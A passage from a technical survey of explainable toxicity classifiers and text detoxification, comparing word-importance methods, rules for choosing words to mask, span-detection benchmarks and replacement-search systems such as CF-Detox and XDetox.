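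where $e_{i,d}$ is the $d$-th number in the embedding of word $i$. The software doesn't have to remove any words, and one backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all of them at once.

Gradient times input can be misleading because a gradient only describes the effect of tiny changes. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the function $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 0.993 at $x = 1$. The curve is almost flat at $x = 1$, with a slope of 0.034, so gradient times input gives only 0.034 to a feature responsible for nearly the whole score. In a toxicity classifier, flattening at the last step, where the logit becomes a probability, shrinks every word's score by the same factor and doesn't change the ranking. Flat regions earlier in the network are more harmful because they can affect one word and not another.

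Sundararajan and colleagues developed integrated gradients to solve this. The method starts from a baseline, an input meant to contain no information, and moves in a straight line to the real text, adding up the gradients on the way:

$$\phi_i = \sum_d (e_{i,d} - e'_{i,d}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(e' + \alpha(e - e')\bigr)}{\partial e_{i,d}}\,d\alpha$$

Here $e$ stands for the embeddings of the text, $e'$ for those of the baseline, and $\alpha$ for the fraction of the way from the baseline to the text. For the function above, with a baseline of 0, the result is the full 0.993. As with Shapley values, the scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the text and the baseline. Software approximates the integral with a sum over many steps. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed between 20 and 300 steps to get within 5% of the right total, and they recommend adding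 more steps if the sum is off.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks", which introduced integrated gradients, uses a baseline of all zeros for text. The paper acknowledges that this isn't valid text, but argues that it works because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. The points between this baseline and the real input aren't valid text either, since no word has half the embedding of "idiot". Integrated gradients therefore still has the problem of unnatural inputs.

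Importance scores depend on the baseline they are measured against. Sarpong and Commey cite work in which a zero baseline and an average baseline gave opposite signs to most features of the same input. Checking the baseline's own toxicity score first makes sense, because if a classifier gives a blank input 0.30, the importance scores for a comment at 0.96 account for only the 0.66 difference. Bhan and colleagues instead use the original toxic text as the baseline for its rewritten version, so the scores show which replacements mattered.

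### Attention weights

BERT and similar classifiers are transformers, networks that process a text in layers. In each layer, every token (a word or part of a word) gets a new vector that mixes in information from the other tokens. Attention weights set how much information comes from each token. The weights used to update a given token are positive and add up to 1, which makes them look like importance scores.

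BERT-type classifiers usually base their verdict on a special summary token at the start of the text. Bhan and colleagues therefore use the attention that this token pays to each word in the last layer, averaged over the layer's $H$ attention heads, which are parallel sets of weights:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \alpha^{h}_{\text{summary},\,i}$$

The classifier computes these weights anyway, so they cost nothing extra.

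Researchers have long disputed whether attention weights explain a model's verdict. Sarpong and Commey recount that critics showed quite different weights can lead to the same or nearly the same prediction. This makes it hard to argue that the weights are the reason for the verdict. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention can still offer one plausible explanation, though not the only one, and proposed testing whether it does so for a particular model.

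Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, note that an attention weight doesn't account for the vector it multiplies, so a word can get a large weight and still contribute little if its vector is small. Attention weights also leave out the token's old vector, which each layer passes on directly alongside the mixture. By the last layer, the vector at the position of "idiot" contains information from the whole sentence, so attention to that position isn't attention to that word alone.

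Attention rollout is meant to fix the last problem by multiplying the attention weights of all layers together, after adjusting them for residual connections. Modarressi and colleagues judge the results inaccurate because rollout still uses only the attention weights. A more basic drawback for detoxification is that attention weights have no sign, so a high weight on "not" in "You are not an idiot" doesn't show whether the word made the sentence look more or less toxic.

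### Following each word through the layers

DecompX, the method that Lee and colleagues use to find toxic words, keeps track of each word's contribution all the way to the verdict. It splits the vector of every token $i$ in every layer $\ell$ into parts, one for each token $k$ of the original text:

$$x_i^{\ell} = \sum_{k} x_{i \leftarrow k}^{\ell}$$

At the start, each token's vector belongs entirely to that token. An attention layer only multiplies vectors and adds them up once its weights are known, so the method can send every part through separately. Other steps are harder to split, and DecompX handles them with three conventions:

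- The network adds constants, known as biases, that don't come from any word. DecompX divides each constant among the words, with larger shares for words whose parts are large and lie along the same direction, positive or negative.
- Each layer rescales its vectors. DecompX rescales every part by the factor that the network applied to the whole vector.
- Each layer also applies a curved function to its numbers, and the function of a sum isn't the sum of the functions. DecompX replaces the curve with a straight line from zero through the actual value, and multiplies every part by the slope of that line.

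DecompX then passes the parts through the classification head, the last piece of the network, which produces a logit for each class. This gives a number $y_{c \leftarrow k}$ for how much token $k$ contributed for or against class $c$, and the numbers for each class add up to its logit. Unlike attention, DecompX therefore separates words that make a text look toxic from words that make it look harmless.

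The total is exact, but how it is split among the words depends on the conventions. Suppose "idiot" contributes 3 to some unit in the network and "friend" contributes −4, and the unit outputs zero whenever their sum is negative. The sum is −1, so the output and its slope are both zero. Both words then get no credit from this unit, even though removing "friend" would raise the output to 3.

Lee and colleagues' formula for the importance of a token adds up its contributions to all classes:

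$$\text{Importance}(t_k) = \sum_{c} y_{c \leftarrow k}$$

Taken literally, this can't be right for a classifier with separate toxic and non-toxic classes, because a word that raised the toxic logit by 2 and lowered the non-toxic logit by 2 would score zero. Lee and colleagues call the result "toxic importance", so they probably count only the toxic class in practice, and anyone who applies the method should do the same.

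Modarressi and colleagues report that DecompX is consistently more faithful than gradient methods and than earlier methods that trace vectors. They left LIME and Shapley values out of the comparison, citing earlier evidence that these are inefficient and unreliable, so their results don't directly show that DecompX is better than KernelSHAP.

### From word pieces to words

Most classifiers split rare words into pieces, so "muppet" might become "mup" and "pet". Gradients, attention and DecompX return a score for each piece, and the software has to combine these into one score per word. Occlusion, LIME and KernelSHAP only need the classifier's output, so they can remove whole words and score them directly.

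Suppose the two pieces of "muppet" score 0.3 and 0.4, and "useless", a single piece in the same comment, scores 0.5. Adding the pieces gives "muppet" 0.7 and ranks it first. Taking their average (0.35) or maximum (0.4) ranks "useless" first. Adding is the natural choice for methods whose scores sum to a known total, because it preserves that total. But when the scores have no sign and every piece contributes some noise, adding can favour words with many pieces.

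Gradient methods have to combine numbers once before this, because they produce a value for each of the several hundred numbers in an embedding. The formulas above add these values up. Li, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *ToxiTrace*, take the length of the vector instead:

$$s_i = \left\lVert e_i \odot \frac{\partial \log P(y \mid x)}{\partial e_i} \right\rVert_2$$

where $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the predicted class and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors number by number. This score is never negative, so it shows that a token mattered but not in which direction. Modarressi and colleagues cite an evaluation that found none of the usual ways of reducing a gradient vector to one number consistently better than the others.

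Combining pieces is especially important in Chinese. Li and colleagues explain that common Chinese models treat each character as a separate token, while toxic expressions usually consist of several characters that are ambiguous on their own. Picking the highest-scoring tokens therefore highlights scattered characters that a reader can't interpret. Instead, they scan the text in both directions for sharp rises and falls in the scores and mark everything in between as one stretch. They also retrain the classifier so that its gradients are larger on toxic passages. A language model identifies these passages, using the first set of scores as a hint.

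### Cost, access and disagreement

The choice of method often depends on how much access you have to the classifier. Perspective API returns only scores, which rules out any method that uses gradients or internal vectors. The table assumes a 20-word comment in which each word is a single token.

| Method | Access needed | Work for a 20-word comment |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Scores | 21 runs of the classifier |
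| Exact Shapley values | Scores | 1,048,576 runs |
| LIME, KernelSHAP | Scores | One run per sampled copy, often thousands |
| Gradient times input | Gradients | One run forwards and one backwards |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | Usually 20 to 300 runs forwards and backwards |
| Attention weights | Internal weights | Nothing beyond the original run |
| DecompX | All internal values | One run, with 400 vectors per layer instead of 20 |

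Bhan and colleagues recommend KernelSHAP if only the classifier's scores are available, integrated gradients if its gradients are too, and attention if the whole model is accessible, because attention requires no extra computation. Their own detoxifier gave similar results with all three. Still, saving computation is a weak reason to choose attention when the same access would also allow integrated gradients or DecompX.

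Different methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a score that equals the smaller of two inputs, with values of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the smaller input, since only it limits the score. Shapley values split the credit equally, because the score is zero if either input is zero. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

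Sarpong and Commey conclude that a disagreement between two methods is evidence about the model only if both make the same assumptions. Their comparison is mathematical and doesn't test the methods on toxic text. For a comment like "Wrong again, idiot", any reasonable method should rank "idiot" first. The choice of method matters more when several words have similar scores, as they probably do in indirect toxicity.

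### The scores explain the classifier

Even a perfect method would explain only the classifier, which can be right for the wrong reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues show this with a classifier that told newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The explanation was correct, but rewriting the highlighted words would not have changed the religious views expressed in the posts.

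The high accuracy that Bhan and colleagues ask of a toxicity classifier is therefore not enough. Their own BERT classifier reached 94.1%, about the same as the classifier that relied on message headers. That accuracy can't rule out similar shortcuts, though it doesn't mean that their classifier used them.

A high score on an unexpected word can also point to something that people missed. Chhablani, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *NLRG at SemEval-2021 Task 5*, applied integrated gradients to models they had trained on ToxicSpans to mark toxic passages. In one of their examples, "See a shrink you pathetic troll", the annotators had marked only "pathetic troll". One model marked the same words, but "shrink" had a higher importance on average than the words it marked. "Shrink" isn't an insult, but telling a stranger to see one is insulting, and replacing only "pathetic troll" would leave that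 insult in place. The high score could mean that the model picked up on this, or simply that it learned that "shrink" often appears near insults.

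## Choosing the words to change and checking them against human marks

Importance scores rank the words of a comment but don't determine how many of them detoxification software should replace. The software has to replace enough words to remove the toxicity without losing most of the original message.

### Fixed numbers and thresholds

The simplest rule takes the same number of top-scoring words from every text. *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) always takes five, because its annotators highlighted between five and six words in an average post of 23. If only one word in a post is toxic, four of the five will be harmless. A proportional rule, such as the top 15% of tokens, adapts to the length of a text but not to how much of it is toxic.

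XDetox masks every token whose DecompX score exceeds a set threshold, so the number of masked tokens can vary. For example, in the sentence "another stupid hateful story by a clueless writer", "stupid" might score 0.45, "hateful" 0.30, "clueless" 0.18, "writer" 0.08, "story" 0.06 and the rest about zero (these scores are invented).

| Threshold | What remains |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | another stupid hateful story by a clueless writer |
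| 0.25 | another … … story by a clueless writer |
| 0.15 | another … … story by a … writer |
| 0.05 | another … … … by a … … |

At 0.25 the sentence still calls the writer clueless. At 0.05 a reader could not tell that it was about a piece of writing, so a language model filling the gaps would have to invent a subject.

Lee and colleagues tried thresholds from 0 to 0.7 in steps of 0.05 and, for each test set, picked the one that best balanced toxicity, fluency and content preservation. They chose 0.25 for the Microaggressions and Social Bias Frames texts, 0.2 for DynaHate and 0.15 for Jigsaw. They list no validation sentences for Jigsaw, so they apparently tuned that threshold on the test sentences. Someone applying XDetox to a new forum would have to run a similar search.

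Even a tuned threshold fails on some texts. XDetox rewrote "You're not bisexual. Bisexuality doesn't exist." as "You're not. It doesn't matter!", which no longer mentions bisexuality. A threshold can also miss toxicity spread across many words, because each word's score may fall below it even though the scores add up to a clear toxic classification.

### Masking words until the verdict changes

Another approach checks the classifier's verdict after every change. Wang, Sudhakar and Ji (2021), in *Simple Text Detoxification by Identifying a Linear Toxic Subspace in Language Model*, use this procedure:

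1. Mask each word of the text in turn and run the classifier on every version.
2. Keep the version with the lowest toxicity score.
3. Repeat with the remaining words until the score falls below 0.25.

A 20-word comment that needs three masks takes 20 + 19 + 18 = 57 classifier runs, but these runs confirm that the masked text passes the classifier, which a fixed threshold on word scores can't guarantee.

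This procedure can also handle the comment "You clown, you idiot", in which occlusion gave each insult an importance of only 0.02. Unless masking another word lowers the score more, the software masks one insult in the first round and the other in the second. But the first choice depends on a tiny difference, and the procedure never undoes a mask.

The method also stops masking words as soon as the classifier no longer labels the text toxic. In Wang and colleagues' example about the clueless writer, their software masked only "stupid" and "hateful". In another, "but hillary's a liar", it masked "liar", which removed the insult and the whole claim with it.

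Wang and colleagues limit the damage by comparing the masked sentence with the original after each round and discarding the result if the similarity in meaning begins to fall. They could discard results because they were building a collection of sentence pairs for a different experiment, but a website that offers to reword comments needs an answer for every comment.

### Finding whole phrases

All of these rules pick words one by one, which works badly for insults such as "waste of space". The two-way scan that Li and colleagues use in ToxiTrace avoids this by marking whole stretches. Let $g_i$ be the score of token $i$, $\mu$ the average score in the text, and $\tau$ the median difference between neighbouring scores. A phrase starts at token $i$ if

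$$g_i > \mu \quad\text{and}\quad g_i - g_{i-1} > \tau$$

It ends at token $i$ if the score drops steeply after it and then levels off:

$$g_i - g_{i+1} > \tau \quad\text{and}\quad g_{i+1} - g_{i+2} \le \tau$$

If the scan finds no such drop, the phrase ends at the last token above the average. The software then merges the results from the two directions.

The method is meant for Chinese, but an English example with invented scores shows why it needs both directions:

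| That | man | is | a | waste | of | space | honestly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

Here $\mu$ is 0.29 and $\tau$ is 0.20. From left to right, a phrase starts and ends at "waste", because the score falls by 0.35 at "of" and then rises again. From right to left, a phrase starts at "space", continues through "of", where the score falls by only 0.15, and ends at "waste". Merging the two gives "waste of space". Taking only the top two words would have left "of" between two gaps, and the replacement would have had to fit around it.

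### Locating words without explaining a classifier

Some detoxifiers find toxic words without feature importance, by looking them up in a fixed list or, like CondBERT, in a list of learned weights. *Methods for Detoxification of Texts for the Russian Language* (2021) describes how CondBERT learns them. The software trains a logistic regression to tell toxic sentences from neutral ones by the words they contain, ignoring the order:

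$$P(\text{toxic}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \sum_i w_i)}}$$

Here $w_i$ is the learned weight of the $i$-th word and $b$ is a constant. Words that occur mostly in toxic sentences get high weights, which CondBERT treats as toxicity levels. This method is fast, but a word that was rare or harmless in the training sentences gets a low weight in every context. Hallinan and colleagues show that CondBERT left an ableist slur in one text and "cotton" in the joke about slavery.

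MaRCo compares two language models instead. Hallinan and colleagues trained one on a million non-toxic comments and the other on 100,000 overtly toxic ones. For each position in a text, MaRCo hides the word and has both models predict what belongs there. It then measures how much the two sets of probabilities, $P^+$ and $P^-$, differ:

$$d_i = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P^+ \,\|\, P^-) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P^- \,\|\, P^+)$$

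where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(A \,\|\, B) = \sum_v A(v)\log\frac{A(v)}{B(v)}$ adds up the differences over every word $v$ in the vocabulary. After "You absolute", for example, the non-toxic model might expect "legend" and the toxic one "idiot", so the disagreement would be large. MaRCo divides each $d_i$ by the average for the text and masks the positions above a threshold, which Lee and colleagues give as 1.2.

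Because the word is hidden while the models make their predictions, $d_i$ doesn't depend on which word is there. "You absolute legend" would get the same score at the last position as "You absolute idiot". MaRCo therefore finds places where toxic and harmless comments tend to differ, and it can mask innocent words. The infilling step can correct this because a third model is given the original sentence and restores the hidden word unless the influence of the other two makes it much less likely.

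This weakens the "cotton" example, which Hallinan and colleagues present as a success on subtle toxicity. MaRCo masked "cotton", but it would have masked "fruit" in the same place, so the example doesn't show that either model detected the allusion to slavery.

### Measuring faithfulness and plausibility

Researchers test the faithfulness of a selection by deleting words and running the classifier again. Let $r$ be the selected words, $x_{\setminus r}$ the text without them, and $f$ the classifier's probability for the class it predicted. Mathew and colleagues use two measures from an earlier benchmark called ERASER:

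$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus r}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r)$$

Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the words that mattered should lower the probability, and sufficiency should be low, because those words alone should be enough to produce the same classification. With the earlier invented scores for "Wrong again, idiot", selecting "idiot" gives a comprehensiveness of 0.96 − 0.20 = 0.76 and a sufficiency of 0.96 − 0.92 = 0.04. Selecting "wrong" gives a comprehensiveness of 0.04 and a sufficiency of 0.82.

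Both measures tend to improve as more words are selected, so they give a fair comparison only between selections of similar size. Like occlusion, they also require running the classifier on fragments that nobody wrote.

Plausibility tests compare the selection with human marks. For ToxicSpans, Pavlopoulos and colleagues use span F1. If $S$ is the set of characters the system marked and $G$ the set people marked, then

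$$P = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|S|}, \qquad R = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|G|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Precision $P$ falls when the system marks text that people did not, and recall $R$ falls when it misses text that people marked. If people marked "pathetic troll" (14 characters) and the system marked only "troll" (5), precision is 1, recall is 0.36 and F1 is 0.53. For a post in which people marked nothing, the system scores 1 if it also marks nothing and 0 otherwise. The final score is the average over all posts.

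Detoxification needs both properties. Replacing the words that the classifier relied on lowers the score but may leave the text just as offensive to readers, while replacing the words that people marked should satisfy readers but may hardly change the score if the classifier relied on something else. *Disagreeing Rationales* adds that measures of this kind usually need a yes-or-no choice for each word, which ignores how strongly people felt about it. They also give no credit for marking a different phrase with the same meaning.

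### Attention and trained taggers on ToxicSpans

In 2022, Pavlopoulos and colleagues compared two kinds of span detector on ToxicSpans. The first kind, taggers, learn from posts with marked spans to label each word as toxic or not. The second kind uses a classifier trained only on whole-post labels and marks the words whose attention weights exceed a threshold tuned on separate posts. The second kind directly tests whether a toxicity classifier's explanations point to the words people would mark.

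| Method | Learned from marked spans? | Span F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SpanBERT tagger | Yes | 63.0 |
| BERT tagger | Yes | 59.7 |
| BiLSTM tagger | Yes | 58.9 |
| BiLSTM classifier, attention | No | 57.7 |
| BERT classifier, attention | No | 49.1 |
| Lookup of words marked in the training posts | Yes | 41.0 |
| Random marking | No | 7.3 |

A BiLSTM is an older type of network that reads a text word by word in both directions. SpanBERT is a version of BERT trained to predict whole hidden stretches of text.

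BERT was a much better classifier than the BiLSTM. It scored a random toxic post above a random harmless one 96.1% of the time, against 90.9% for the BiLSTM. Yet its attention agreed less with the human marks, by almost nine points. The BERT attention detector averages the attention heads in the last layer. Bhan and colleagues recommend nearly the same method because it takes little compute, so this result is another reason to be cautious about using it.

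When Pavlopoulos and colleagues trained the BiLSTM classifier on 80,000 more posts, its ranking accuracy rose from 90.9% to 94.2% and its span F1 from 57.7 to 58.8. The comparison with BERT therefore doesn't show that accuracy harms explanations. BERT's weakness more likely lies in its attention weights, since the vectors in its last layer already mix information from the whole sentence.

The rule for empty posts also inflates the low scores. About 5,000 of the 11,000 posts have no marked span, so a program that never marked anything would score about 45. That is higher than the word lookup's score and only about four points below that of BERT's attention. The best tagger also has trouble with these posts. For example, it marked "losers" in a complaint about "a cabal of losers", where the annotators had marked nothing.

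*You Only Prompt Once* (He, Zannettou and colleagues, 2023) reached a similar score with a different method. It left a language model unchanged but trained a short prefix of numbers, placed before the input, to make the model copy each post without the toxic parts. The text missing from the copy was marked as the toxic span. The method's F1 was 64.3%, against 64.0% for SpanBERT, a difference too small to matter. Most detectors are still taggers, according to *MUTEX* (2026), which presents a tagger for Urdu.

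### Accuracy and explanations on HateXplain

In HateXplain, Mathew and colleagues measured faithfulness as well as plausibility. They collected posts by searching for offensive words, so the results mostly concern explicit toxicity. They also trained some models to match the annotators' highlights by penalizing attention that differed from them.

*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea with Supervised Rational Attention (SRA), which trains a single attention head in BERT's eighth layer to match the words that at least half of the annotators highlighted. The table compares SRA with models from the original study, including a recurrent network similar to the BiLSTM above.

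| Model | Accuracy | Token F1 | IoU F1 | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network trained on highlights, attention | 0.629 | 0.506 | 0.222 | 0.841 | 0.281 |
| BERT, attention | 0.690 | 0.497 | 0.130 | 0.778 | 0.447 |
| BERT trained on highlights, attention | 0.698 | 0.411 | 0.120 | 0.626 | 0.424 |
| BERT trained on highlights, LIME | 0.698 | 0.452 | 0.112 | 0.722 | 0.500 |
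| SRA | 0.696 | 0.651 | 0.539 | 0.753 | 0.417 |

Token F1 is like span F1 but counts tokens. IoU F1 counts a selection as correct if its overlap with the human marks is more than half of all the text marked by the model, the humans or both. AUPRC summarises precision and recall over all possible thresholds, so it measures how well the model ranks the words, regardless of how many are selected.

Among the original models, BERT trained on human highlights was the most accurate, but its attention matched those highlights less closely than that of the recurrent network, which was seven points less accurate. The results don't show a simple trade-off between accuracy and explanation quality, since plain BERT was nearly as plausible as the recurrent network by token F1 and far more faithful.

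SRA raised IoU F1 to 0.539 and kept almost all of the accuracy. But its AUPRC is slightly below plain BERT's, so its attention doesn't rank the words any better. Most of the gain probably comes from selecting a more suitable number of words. The rule for selecting words from the scores can therefore matter as much as the scores.

SRA also didn't make the explanations more faithful by the deletion test, as its comprehensiveness of 0.417 is lower than plain BERT's 0.447. This is understandable, because the training shapes only one of 144 attention heads, so the model can highlight the right words with that head and still base its classification on the others. When Mathew and colleagues increased the penalty on attention in their own models, agreement with people rose but comprehensiveness fell. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*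 (2024) also improved plausibility on this dataset but lost some accuracy and comprehensiveness.

### Training the gradients with ToxiTrace

ToxiTrace (Li et al., April 2026) trains a classifier's gradients instead of its attention, so the training acts on what the classifier responds to.

The procedure needs no human span marks. Li and colleagues first train a Chinese BERT-type classifier on ordinary toxic and non-toxic labels. They scan its scores for phrases and pass these, with the full text, to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which returns a corrected list of toxic phrases. They then continue training the classifier with added losses, which are penalties that the training tries to reduce. Let $g_i$ be the length of the gradient for token $i$, $T$ the tokens in Gemini's phrases, and $N$ all other tokens. The first loss compares every toxic token with every other one:

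$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \frac{1}{|T|\,|N|} \sum_{i \in T} \sum_{j \in N} \max(0,\; g_j - g_i + 1)$$

It reaches zero only when every toxic token's gradient is at least 1 larger than every non-toxic token's. A toxic token with a gradient of 2.5 and a non-toxic token with a gradient of 1.8 would still add 0.3, because the gap between them is only 0.7.

Ranking alone doesn't fix the size of the gradients, so a second loss pushes the two groups apart within each sentence:

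$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{push}} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i \in T}\max(0,\; t - g_i) + \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{j \in N}\max(0,\; g_j - q)\right]$$

Here $q$ is the 15th percentile of the gradients in the sentence, and the gradients of non-toxic tokens should fall below it. The target $t$ for toxic tokens is 1.1 times the largest gradient in the sentence, with a cap that never took effect. Because no token can reach a target above the current maximum, this loss keeps pushing toxic gradients upwards throughout training.

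An additional sentence-level loss helps the model separate toxic from harmless text. For each text, another Gemini model writes one reason to call it toxic and one to call it harmless, and the loss uses these pairs in training.

Li and colleagues tested the result on 2,533 Chinese texts in which people had marked the toxic spans. They used LIME, attention and integrated gradients to explain a classifier trained only on labels.

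| Method | Character F1 (%) | Time for the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 33.2 | 42 seconds |
| Gradient scores, top 15% | 43.0 | 2 minutes |
| LIME | 47.9 | 27 minutes |
| Integrated gradients | 49.9 | 1.2 hours |
| Gradient scores, phrase scan | 55.2 | 2 minutes |
| Qwen3-8B, a small language model | 74.7 | 15 minutes |
| ToxiTrace | 77.6 | 2 minutes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.7 | 1.5 hours |

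Scanning for phrases instead of taking the top 15% adds 12 points without any retraining. The new training adds another 22 points. Accuracy didn't fall, and on one Chinese test set it rose from 82.7% to 83.8%.

Nearly all of the gain from training comes from the gradient losses. Without them, F1 for overlapping phrases falls from 77.9 to 65.2, about the same as for the untreated classifier. The gain also depends on the quality of Gemini's phrases. When Li and colleagues trained on the classifier's own highlights instead, F1 was 72.0, because the model missed many more toxic phrases. ToxiTrace is thus largely a fast way to imitate Gemini's marking, and its success doesn't show that a classifier trained on labels alone will learn where the toxicity is.

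ToxiTrace did better than SRA on faithfulness. Masking the phrases that ToxiTrace found lowered the classifier's confidence more than masking the phrases found using the untreated classifier. Masking the same number of random tokens raised average confidence from 0.887 to 0.902, so the drop wasn't due to missing text alone.

Human marks, and marks modelled on them, can still be a poor guide to which words need replacing. The instructions for Gemini include a remark that taxi drivers from Henan and Jiangxi are "pretty ruthless", and the sample answer marks both group names as well as the insult. The names help explain why the remark is offensive, but a rewrite could keep them and change only "pretty ruthless".

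Li and colleagues have tried ToxiTrace only on Chinese. They expect less benefit in English, where ordinary training often already concentrates the gradients on important words.

### Asking a language model to mark the words

Although Gemini scored highest in that test, Atil and colleagues found in 2025 that skipping the classifier and asking a language model directly for the toxic words in English texts worked less well than training a tagger. The trained tagger, SpanBERT, reached an F1 of 0.70, compared with 0.65 for GPT-4o, 0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.49 for o4-mini.

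Of the two strongest language models, GPT-4o marked too much, with a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.79, while Claude marked too little, with a precision of 0.66 and a recall of 0.45. Both received the same instructions, so the difference seems to come from the models themselves. In detoxification, marking too much would lose content and marking too little would leave toxicity behind, as with a threshold set too low or too high.

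Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Claude's score slightly, to 0.56, but lowered GPT-4o's to 0.59. Adding a few similar marked examples to the prompt helped some models, but none scored higher than SpanBERT. Most systems did much better when the annotators had marked the whole sentence than when they had marked part of it, but only the partial marks help with replacing words.

The Chinese and English results aren't directly comparable. The prompt for the Chinese test stated that every sentence contained toxic phrases and included worked examples, so the models never had to decide whether there was anything to mark. All the language models tested are also well behind current ones, so the scores probably understate what a good prompt can achieve now. Newer systems still have to specify how much to mark, and *SPAR-Hate* (2026) does this with a written instruction to find the "shortest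 decisive span" that contains the abuse.

The words a language model marks as toxic may not be the ones that led a separate toxicity classifier to flag a comment. This doesn't matter if a website only wants wording that readers find less offensive. If the rewritten comment also has to pass a particular classifier, the software needs to run that classifier on the result.

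## Replacing the chosen words

Once detoxification software has picked the words to change, a language model can suggest replacements, but its top suggestion for replacing an insult is often another insult. CF-Detox, built by Bhan and colleagues, therefore runs a toxicity classifier on every suggestion. XDetox combines three language models, one of which steers the choice away from toxic wording.

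### The search in CF-Detox

CF-Detox looks for a counterfactual, a minimally changed text that the classifier labels non-toxic. Its search procedure comes from *TIGTEC* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2023), a general method for explaining text classifiers:

1. Rank the words of the text by importance.
2. Mask one of the top words and have a BERT-type model suggest words for the gap. Do the same, separately, for each of the other top words.
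3. Calculate a cost for every resulting text, and keep the few with the lowest cost for each masked word.
4. Accept any text that the classifier finds clearly non-toxic, and put the others on a waiting list.
5. If no text has passed, take the one with the lowest cost from the waiting list and repeat the steps, up to a set limit.

The cost of a candidate $x'$ for the original text $x$ is

$$\text{cost}(x') = -\bigl(p(x') - \alpha\, d(x,x')\bigr), \qquad d(x,x') = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 - s(x,x')\bigr)$$

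Here $p(x')$ is the classifier's probability that the candidate is non-toxic, and $s$ is the similarity in meaning between the two texts, calculated from embeddings of whole sentences. The weight $\alpha$ is 0.3. Suppose the search masks "idiot" in "The idiot forgot the attachment" and gets three suggestions (the figures are invented):

| Replacement | Probability of non-toxic | Similarity | Cost |
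|---|---|---|---|
| fool | 0.10 | 0.96 | −0.09 |
| genius | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.87 |
| intern | 0.97 | 0.70 | −0.93 |

CF-Detox chooses "intern", although it is the least similar to the original and adds a claim about who forgot the attachment. The fall in similarity from 0.96 to 0.70 adds a penalty of only 0.04, so the classifier's output almost always determines the choice. CF-Detox preserves content mainly by changing few words, and much less through the similarity term. "Genius" would also pass, because this imaginary classifier doesn't recognise the sarcastic insult.

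For film reviews, Bhan and colleagues masked four words per round and took 50 suggestions for each word, so they had 200 candidates to run through the classifier each round. They kept the best four for each word and accepted a candidate only if the probability of the target class was at least 0.65.

The waiting list is useful when a comment contains several insults. In "You clown, you idiot", replacing either insult leaves the other, so no candidate passes in the first round. The search then continues from the best partly rewritten version. If a change does not lead to a passing candidate, the search can return to another version on the list, which a procedure that masks one word after another and never undoes a choice cannot do.

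To measure how much the importance scores contribute, Bhan and colleagues also ran the search with random scores. The task was to change a classifier's label for film reviews from positive to negative or the reverse. The search succeeded 92.0% of the time with random scores, 96.2% with attention and 95.6% with Shapley values. It changed 9.4% of the words with random scores, 4.2% with attention and 4.4% with Shapley values. The search tries so many replacements that it usually succeeds whichever words it starts with, so the main benefit of good importance scores is that they cut the number of changed words by about half.

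### Removing unnecessary changes

Even with good scores, the search sometimes changes more than necessary. In one of Bhan and colleagues' examples, it replaced an expletive with "hell" but also changed "you" to "they". The second change didn't reduce the toxicity, and it altered who the sentence was about.

CF-Detox detects such changes with counterfactual feature importance, a score for how much each replacement contributed to the new verdict. Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2023) proposed the idea in *Enhancing textual counterfactual explanation intelligibility through Counterfactual Feature Importance* to make counterfactuals with many changes easier to read. CF-Detox computes the scores with integrated gradients, using the original text as the baseline. It then repeats the search from the original text, this time ranking the words by these scores. In the example, the second search would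 start with the expletive and, if replacing that word is enough, stop before reaching "you".

Bhan and colleagues applied this refinement to rewrites with at least two changed tokens. Depending on the test set and classifier, it increased the share of words left unchanged by 0.9% to 4.8% and similarity by 0.3% to 2.0%. The gains were largest on DynaHate, which contains the most toxic texts. It would have been useful to compare this with a simpler check, which restores each original word in turn and tests whether the classifier still labels the text non-toxic. For a rewrite with two changes, this takes only two classifier runs.

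### CF-Detox against older systems

Bhan and colleagues compared three earlier systems with a version of CF-Detox that used a BERT classifier and KernelSHAP. A toxicity classifier other than the one that guided the search judged the rewrites. The table gives the share of rewrites that this classifier found non-toxic and the rewrites' similarity in meaning to the originals, on a scale up to 100.

| System | DynaHate: non-toxic | DynaHate: similarity | MAgr: non-toxic | MAgr: similarity | SBF: non-toxic | SBF: similarity |
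|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CondBERT | 92.3% | 68.8 | 98.1% | 66.2 | 95.9% | 75.6 |
| ParaGeDi | 89.9% | 71.2 | 91.6% | 78.4 | 91.7% | 75.6 |
| MaRCo | 70.2% | 68.4 | 82.1% | 65.2 | 70.2% | 74.7 |
| CF-Detox | 82.9% | 86.4 | 95.1% | 84.6 | 87.6% | 90.2 |

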